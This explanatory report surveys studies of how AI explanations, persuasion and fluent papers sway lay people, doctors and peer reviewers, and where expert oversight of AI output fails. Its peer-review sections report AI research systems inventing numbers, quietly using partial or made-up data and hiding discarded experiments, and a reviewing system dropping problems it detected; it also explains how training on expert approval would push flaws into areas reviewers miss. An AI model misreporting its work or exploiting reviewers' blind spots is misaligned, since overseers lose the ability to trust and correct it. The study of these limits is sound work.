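To isolate the effect of the prose, researchers have to hold the AI's answer fixed and change only what comes with it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) did this with photographs of skin conditions. In the first part of the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Depending on the group, its answer came with only a confidence figure, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, with similar images, or with a plain-language explanation from the model GPT-4V.

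| What came with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. About two-thirds of the loss from wrong answers occurred even without an explanation. On average, lay people still gained more with explanations (7.7 points) than with the bare answer (4.8), because the AI was right five times in six. But they gained by agreeing with a good source, and their agreement gave little indication of which answers were right.

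The wrong explanations seldom described features that were not there, and more often applied a genuine medical criterion to a feature that was ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma and pointed out that one half did not match the other. Doctors do look for asymmetry when they suspect melanoma, along with irregular borders and uneven colour, so the explanation has the form of a doctor's reasoning and looks like it to someone without training. The quality of an explanation mattered surprisingly little. When the AI was right, written explanations helped lay people more than heat maps and similar images did, most noticeably when dermatologists had rated the explanations poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

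In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition themselves instead of choosing between two. Wrong AI answers had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever form the explanation took. Written explanations also helped them least. The bare answer raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by about 26 points compared with no AI, and the written explanation raised it by about 18, although the difference could be chance. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

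This is the section's best evidence that experts can see through fluent text, but it is weaker than it looks. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, because they were not dermatologists and had only a photograph to work from. Wrong advice could hardly lower an accuracy that was already so low. The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time.

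To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. But the label also applies to people who ignored the AI and found the cases hard. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. The difference between students and physicians may therefore partly reflect skill.

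The researchers randomly assigned participants either to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer or to see the AI's answer first, so comparing these two groups is fairer. Among physicians who got written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, the largest increase for any form of explanation. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, so each group had about 19 people, and the increase amounts to three or four of them. The order made no clear difference to the physicians' final accuracy.

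Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That seems sensible, and it takes little time when the question is short. It is harder to do with a proof or a research paper, because a reviewer can't judge an argument without reading it. The nearest equivalent may be to read only the claim, write down which step ought to be hardest, and then examine that step in the text.

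### Beginners

Junior medical students know some of the vocabulary but have little experience, and they had the worst scores in this group of studies. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students to three groups of 37. According to Solan (2026) in *AACE Endocrine AI*, all the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI-generated explanations, and one received misleading explanations of similar length and format, which often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion.

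Students without explanations got 21% of the questions right, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading ones 9%. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted. On the questions where the misleading explanations were most persuasive, 82% of the students who saw them picked the promoted option, compared with 18% of those without explanations. Both kinds of explanation made students more confident, so their confidence did not indicate whether an explanation was sound.

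Students in the misleading group followed the explanation in roughly 64% of their answers. If students simply did what the AI suggested, those given correct explanations should also have scored about 64%, but they scored 23%. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to one option, or the misleading ones may have built on mistakes the students were already inclined to make. Either way, the trial doesn't give a general ratio of harm to benefit. Its questions were also extremely hard for these students, and guessing among the five options would have scored 20%.

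The balance of help and harm was better in a classroom exercise with a real chatbot. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose overall, though 26 students got worse while 65 improved. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that the AI had changed their minds but apparently could not tell whether it had helped.

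Outside feedback can correct this. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants had an adviser that always argued for the wrong answer, and others had one that always argued for the right answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon became wary of the adviser that was always wrong. It persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the adviser that was always right. Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The participants in the first experiment were undergraduates, and the researchers chose questions people found difficult, so a specialist might notice the problem much sooner. But a referee who approves a subtly wrong proof gets no such feedback unless someone else later finds the flaw.

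### When the experts are the persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested experts as persuaders, so it isn't direct evidence that AI can persuade experts. It compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the policy issues and had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid preparation and a chance to win cash prizes. They shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

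The experts in these experiments did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were not reviewers trained in the subject. The experiments measured agreement with policy positions, which have no answer key, and nobody was asked to find a flaw, so the results don't show how often people catch flaws. The closest evidence is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But being well informed about a policy takes much less expertise than refereeing an argument about it.

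In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had since been coached. Its advantage therefore appears to have come more from the amount of information it could supply than from better phrasing. Reviewers don't have to answer in real time, but their time is limited too. Suppose a reviewer can check ten claims in an afternoon. They could check half of an argument that makes 20 claims but only a tenth of one that makes 100, and would have to judge the other 90 claims by appearance.

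## Why experts can be most exposed where they feel surest

Reviewers who cannot check every claim usually spend their time on the claims they doubt. This works only if those are the claims most likely to be wrong. Psychologists use the word calibration for the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Researchers measure it by asking people many questions, recording how confident they are in each answer, and counting how many answers at each confidence level are correct. The table gives invented results for two reviewers who each judged 300 arguments, 100 at each of three confidence levels.

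| Stated confidence | Reviewer A: share correct | Reviewer B: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated. Reviewer B is 78% confident on average but right only 63% of the time. The gap is widest when B is most confident, which is also when B is least likely to ask for help.

Good calibration doesn't always make confidence useful. Someone who is 70% confident about every argument, and right about 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which arguments need a second look. Psychologists therefore also measure resolution, which is how well differences in confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

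### Which flaws survive a review

Experts remove the flaws they can see, so most of the flaws left after review are of kinds they miss. Suppose a clinician reviews an AI system's arguments for new treatments, which contain 100 flaws, half in the medical reasoning and half in the statistics.

| | Medical reasoning | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws submitted | 50 | 50 |
| Detection rate the clinician expects | 80% | 80% |
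| Actual detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Flaws that survive | 10 | 35 |

Half the flaws were statistical before the review. Afterwards, 45 flaws remain, and 35 of them (78%) are statistical. The clinician expects only 20 to remain, ten of each kind.

The low detection rate alone makes statistical flaws pile up, and overconfidence keeps the clinician from doing anything about them. A clinician who knew about the weakness could hand the statistics to someone who catches 80% of statistical flaws, and 20 flaws would survive instead of 45. Rereading would help less. If a second reading caught the same share of each kind of remaining flaw, about 27 flaws would survive, more than 90% of them statistical.

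This can happen without the system intending anything, but training it on expert approval would make the effect stronger. In the example, the clinician approves 20% of flawed medical arguments and 70% of flawed statistical ones, so training would discourage medical errors far more. The clinician would see the medical reasoning improve and might wrongly assume that the statistics had improved as much. This account fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training made their models more convincing but no more accurate.

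The arithmetic is simple, but it is an empirical question whether real experts expect to catch 80% of flaws where they catch 30%.

### Doctors' confidence in hard cases

Doctors' confidence seems to fall too little when cases get harder. Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder, and revealed each case in stages, from the patient's history to the test results. After each stage, the internists listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. These ratings can't be read as probabilities of being right, but they fell far less than accuracy did. The more confident internists also requested fewer additional tests.

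*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study that builds on this experiment, suggests that this happens because doctors need the same knowledge to judge whether a diagnosis is likely to be right as they need to make it. If so, a doctor who lacks that knowledge can't tell when their diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

Other studies have found milder versions of the pattern. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns got 65% of easy cases right with average confidence of 6.3 out of 10, and 40% of difficult cases right with average confidence of 5.4. Feedback improved their calibration on the easy cases but not on the difficult ones. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both for the 60 cases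 they solved and for the 51 they got wrong. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants' average confidence on seven cases stayed between 6.1 and 7.2, while their accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%.

Confidence is sometimes a better guide to accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* reports a strong association between the two. In its three test settings, clinicians who felt mildly or very confident were right 52.8%, 66.4% and 78.1% of the time, compared with 48.7%, 60.0% and 71.2% for all clinicians, a difference of only four to seven percentage points.

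Researchers who pick cases that most doctors get wrong will almost inevitably find overconfidence, because a doctor can't tell in advance that a case belongs to that group. Such cases are a poor guide to how doctors do on ordinary ones, but they are more informative about expert review, because the flaws that remain after review are also ones that experts tended to misjudge.

### Real experts and people who feel like experts

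Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared the confidence of experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Dinerstein (2024), in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, quotes one of the true-or-false questions, which was whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. (It doesn't. It means that if the null hypothesis were true, results at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time.)

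The experts were less overconfident overall, largely because they got more answers right. But when they were wrong, they were as confident as the nonexperts, and sometimes more so. According to Dinerstein, the experts' better calibration disappeared once the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. Confidence in wrong answers matters most for review, because a flawed argument passes when the reviewer is wrongly satisfied with it. However, the participants answered short questions, and a reviewer working through a whole argument has more chances to become suspicious.

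People who merely feel like experts are at greater risk of claiming knowledge they don't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various terms, some of which the researchers had invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of made-up financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken this link. In another study, the researchers made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and those people then claimed to know places that don't exist.

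That paper was about people's sense of their own expertise. A follow-up by the same team, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), combined 17 studies and found that people who really knew more about a topic made fewer false claims. Experts in medicine and developmental psychology also made fewer than novices did. The team describes the protection as modest, and the follow-up is not an independent replication. The result does fit First Proof, where all three specialist referees noticed that the AI had cited a theorem that did not exist. A reviewer who only felt expert in the subject might have thought they remembered it.

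### Judging outside one's field

Experts may most easily overrate their knowledge just outside their own field, where much of the vocabulary is familiar. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) says experts trespass when they judge a question in another field without that field's evidence or the skills to interpret it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested such treatments and concluded that they did not work as claimed.

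Pauling's case was conspicuous, but Ballantyne thinks that experts often trespass without noticing, because many questions need evidence from several fields. To explain the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. He considers three defences that a trespasser might offer and thinks that each rarely succeeds:

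- *The other field has nothing relevant to add.* An outsider usually has to learn a good deal about the field to know this.
- *Evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question.* If it did, the trespasser would have to explain why other researchers are still debating it.
- *The trespasser's skills transfer.* They may, but the trespasser would still lack the other field's evidence.

Ballantyne concludes that experts who judge questions in another field should usually either learn that field or lower their confidence. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that outsiders can justifiably rely on relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they also know whom to defer to and how.

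An AI argument can make it harder for experts to notice that they are judging questions outside their field, because it summarises the other field's evidence for them. A clinician who reads three pages of statistics in an AI-written treatment proposal may feel well informed, but has seen only the evidence the system selected.

### Evidence that contradicts the AI

Misplaced confidence would do less harm if experience soon corrected it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether experience does this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. An AI system labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not, but the labels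 were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Other patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
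| Judged effectiveness for other patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability and gave it an average of 3.65 out of 5. The researchers did not ask for this rating in the second experiment.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look better than they were. They gave the effective drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other. This does not excuse the physicians in the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often.

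Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable to defer to the AI, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. Attributing the labels to an AI may not have caused the errors, because lay people had made the same ones in an earlier version of the task that did not explicitly say the labels came from an AI.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used a more familiar task in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, who ranged from final-year medical students to senior physicians, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system advised them, and they were told it had scored 96% in validation. The researchers made its advice correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second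 ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% of them mentioned the AI's decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed it.

Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, as Xu and colleagues recommend for clinicians. The accuracy of these first answers held steady, but participants became less confident in them and often gave up correct ones when the AI's answer differed. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That block combined wrong advice with mismatched sounds and images, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

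*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even when it was performing as well as expected. Clinicians may react more easily to an obvious mistake than to a falling success rate, which nobody notices without keeping count.

### When confidence is justified

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts who use it well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for instance, could recognise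 dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

Weather forecasters make similar predictions again and again, and soon see whether they were right. Even so, they are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasting hail, which is rarer and gives them less practice. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals.

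Experts who make long-term political forecasts lack these advantages. Kahneman and Klein describe research by Philip Tetlock, who followed such forecasts for years and found that highly educated, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, arguing that large-scale history is too complex to forecast.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. His hunches kept coming true, much as the labels in Vinas's first experiment seemed to.

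Without good feedback, people often base their confidence on how consistent the information is. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy evidence can produce strong confidence if the pieces repeat and support one another. The pieces of a fluent AI argument can easily do this.

Firm confidence is still valuable when it rests on real knowledge. A physicist can reject a 200-page design for a perpetual-motion machine without finding the faulty step, because the conclusion contradicts some of the best-tested laws in science. A long, clever but wrong argument would easily persuade a reviewer who gave up every belief they could not immediately defend.

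That firmness lowers accuracy when the AI is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model gave no supporting citation, physicians who were right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time, but those who were wrong accepted correct advice only 34% of the time. With a supporting citation, these figures were 35% and 77%. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change. Based on these figures, the firmer pattern would produce more correct answers if the model were right in fewer than about 57% of the disagreements in which one side was right, and the more flexible pattern would produce more above that.

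### Where reviewers get the feedback they need

Reviewers of AI arguments need to find out fairly soon which of the arguments they accepted were flawed. Experience with human authors only partly substitutes for this feedback, and even experience with one AI model may be out of date once a new model replaces it.

Programming often meets the condition. Much faulty code fails a test or crashes within days, although a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Short-range forecasting meets it too, as do diagnoses that a biopsy or laboratory culture soon confirms or rules out, provided the result reaches the doctor who made them. The experiment with interns suggests that even then, feedback may help more with easy cases than with hard ones.

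Mathematics meets only half of the condition. It is as regular as any subject, and Kahneman and Klein list mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise. But although a counterexample or a calculation can settle some questions quickly, feedback is slow when a long proof depends on a subtle step.

Literature syntheses seldom meet the condition, and neither do diagnoses when nobody follows up with the patient. Long-range policy arguments are furthest from meeting it, because even when the outcome is known, other causes will have contributed to it. In these fields, a reviewer's feeling of certainty is weak evidence that an AI argument is sound, even if the reviewer has had a long and successful career.

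## AI-written abstracts and papers in peer review

Peer reviewers seldom find out which of the papers they approved were flawed. They may learn whether the editor accepted a paper, but that only shows whether the editor agreed with them. If a result turns out to be wrong, people often discover this years later, and nobody tells the original reviewers.

At a journal, an editor first rejects submissions that are off topic or obviously weak, then finds two or three specialists, usually unpaid, to review each of the rest. Each specialist reads the paper alone, writes comments and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor then decides. Large computer-science conferences add numerical scores and several layers of committee. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the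 Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each paper got at least two human reviews, and senior committee members rejected some papers. The rest got further reviews, and their authors could reply.

Reviewers rarely rerun the code, inspect the raw data or repeat an experiment. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) notes that journals and conferences mostly evaluate the finished paper and only occasionally its code. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the work, as described, supports the conclusion, but must trust that the description is accurate.

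Recognizing that a machine wrote a paper is a different task for reviewers than recognizing that the paper is wrong, because people write plenty of wrong papers and an AI system can write a correct one.

### What reviewers missed before AI

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. In 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript to reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and about two-thirds of those who replied failed to notice that its conclusions did not follow from its results. In the same year, according to *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. In the largest of these tests, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three faulty papers to reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal.

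| Study | Reviewers approached | Errors planted per paper | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 262 | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major ones |
| Godlee and colleagues | 420 (221 replied) | 8 | Median of 2; 16% of reviewers found none |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor | On average 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 of the major ones in the three papers |

These shares don't measure how well reviewers can detect errors, because a reviewer can reject a paper after finding one serious error. A reviewer in one of the *BMJ* tests made this point in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. He had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. Counting the errors he reported would make him look careless, although he had reached the right decision.

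Other reviewers missed important errors. The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study most often found biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them.

Reviewers also have nine chances to become suspicious of a paper with nine major errors. If a paper has only one, and each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding it (the average for the first *BMJ* paper), the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers finds it is about 64%. The real figure would probably be lower, since some errors are hard for everybody to find.

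Training helped a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of the medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7, but it rates the certainty as low. The difference was no longer apparent six months later, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes reforms in scientific publishing. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. This was correct for these papers, but the test included no sound ones, so we can't tell whether training also increased false rejections.

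Reviewers also had limited time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, with or without training.

Reviewers also seem to check a paper less carefully when they like its result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a trial in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment worked. Those who read the positive version found fewer errors, scored the methods higher, and were more likely to recommend publication. An AI system that learned to favour positive results could therefore get an easier review without improving its methods.

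### Recognising a machine's writing

In 2023, Gao and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether scientists could recognise AI writing. They gave ChatGPT the titles and journals of 50 medical papers and asked it to write abstracts. Reviewers then read a mixture of real and generated abstracts, knowing that some were generated. They identified 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for AI writing.

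ChatGPT had no data, so it made up the results in its abstracts. In that experiment, anyone who correctly identified an abstract as AI-written had also identified a fabrication. Reviewers can no longer safely assume this link, because researchers now use language models to write up real experiments. A reviewer might correctly identify a text as AI-generated and still not know whether its results are real.

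The reviewers' error rates would also cause problems in practice. If a journal received 1,000 abstracts, 100 of them AI-written, reviewers as accurate as Gao's would flag 68 of the AI-written abstracts and 126 of the 900 human-written ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged abstracts would be human-written. Language models have improved since 2023, so the error rates may be higher now.

Conferences now use technical methods to enforce their rules on AI, including those for reviewers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, describe how the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 used watermarked PDFs to find reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did so anyway. The conference flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. Watermarking can show that a reviewer broke the agreement, but not whether the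 review was good.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose an idea, write and run the code, plot the results and write the paper. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of its papers for peer review at a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with a lower standard for acceptance. This workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited interesting negative results in deep learning.

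The team gave the system the workshop's theme, kept its most promising output at each stage, and chose to submit three papers that fitted the theme and were formatted correctly. The team also checked that the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea, but nobody edited the papers or the experiments. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones.

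One of the three papers received scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because it had agreed in advance to withdraw any AI-generated submission. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

The result shows that an AI system could write a paper that specialists considered good enough for this workshop, a new achievement at the time. It is much weaker evidence about whether reviewers can catch flaws. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so at least two of three randomly chosen papers would usually have been accepted. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the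 main conference, which implies that the workshop's reviewers did not make a mistake.

During the selection, the team also checked the code, which peer reviewers usually don't do. A method can fail because the idea is bad or because the code is wrong, and a reader who sees only the paper may be unable to tell which. Without this check, a programming mistake might have passed as an interesting negative result.

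The system often made such mistakes. Yamada and colleagues list its common faults as naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, weak methods, errors in running experiments, figures repeated in the appendix, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. A careful reader could find the repeated figures and many of the weak ideas from the paper alone, but would need the code to find most implementation errors.

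Papers from other AI systems have since passed review, including one at the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading meeting on language processing. Luo and colleagues point out that people were involved in these papers to varying degrees. The system behind the ACL paper, Zochi, requires human experts to check its work at three stages.

### Faults that the paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues looked for faults that a reader of the finished paper would probably miss. They tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, on a task they had invented so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each system had to develop a method for identifying strings of coloured shapes that satisfied a hidden rule. The researchers controlled the rule and the data, so they could build in checks for these faults. For example, if they flipped 20% of the labels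 in the test data at random, even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers.

Neither system looked at them in this way, and there was no evidence that either deliberately chose flattering measures of success. But both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in their papers. When choosing standard datasets for a test, they tended to pick those on which earlier methods had done well, or the first few in the list.

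Both systems also used test results to help decide which experiments to report. This can make a useless method look good. Suppose a system tries 20 methods that only guess, each on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They will score about 50% on average, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 53%. A reader who sees only that result might reasonably think the method was better than guessing. The reader could not see the flaw in the paper, because the paper omits the other 19 results.

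Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the work for such faults to see how much a reviewer could find. It classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the paper, about the rate expected by chance, and 74% when also given the system's logs and code. A human specialist might do better, but could not tell how many experiments a system had discarded if the paper did not mention them. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for AI-generated research. That would help only if somebody examined them, and a reviewer with two hours would probably need software to do it.

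Wrong numbers can be just as hard to see, because an invented number looks like any other in a table until somebody compares it with the experiment's output. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Beel and colleagues' independent evaluation of the AI Scientist. Coding errors stopped five of the system's 12 experiments, and four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or invented numbers.

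Invented citations, by contrast, are easy to check, since anyone can search for the title, but reviewers still miss them. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference, roughly 1% of the papers it had scanned. An invented citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up that source. The paper's conclusion may still be right, but its argument is flawed if it depends on what the source supposedly found.

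### An AI review for every paper

If reviewers have too little time to check everything, AI might do some of the checking. In the AAAI-26 pilot, each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review. These reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, from the framing of the problem to the importance of the contribution. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating access to its models.

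Biswas and colleagues also tested the system with planted errors. A language model inserted errors, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference, and the system reviewed the altered versions. Another model judged whether each review had identified the error. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model a single instruction to review each paper.

| Kind of error | Errors planted | Found with a single instruction | Found by the full system |
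|---|---|---|---|
| How the paper frames its problem | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

These figures are well above the 29% to 33% of major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, but the tests can't be compared directly because their subjects and errors differed, and no human reviewers read the altered AAAI papers. The AAAI test also counted only the errors that the system found, so a long review with many doubtful complaints would have had more chances to include the right one. Both the planted errors and the judgements came from language models, which might notice each other's errors more easily than natural ones.

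The stage that dealt with significance found 53% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. A system can detect a problem and then leave it out of its summary.

The researchers also asked authors and committee members to rate the reviews, and received 5,834 responses, about 2,000 on AI reviews and 3,800 on human ones. On a scale from −2 to +2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

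The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. It also measured opinions of the reviews, and nobody checked whether the errors that respondents credited a review with finding were real. The committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

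### Reviews that authors can game

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not write reviews, partly because AI reviews are too alike. They generated AI reviews for 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared them with the human reviews. On a standard measure of text similarity, AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more similar to one another than human reviews were. The systems also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. If a second reviewer mostly repeats the first, it is likely to miss the same errors.

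Their other reason is that authors can raise AI scores without doing better research. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper along with its AI review and asked for a rewrite, a practice they call "paper laundering". AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. Some of that gain might be deserved, since clearer writing makes a paper better. But the rewrites added no new experiments, so the higher scores could not mean stronger evidence.

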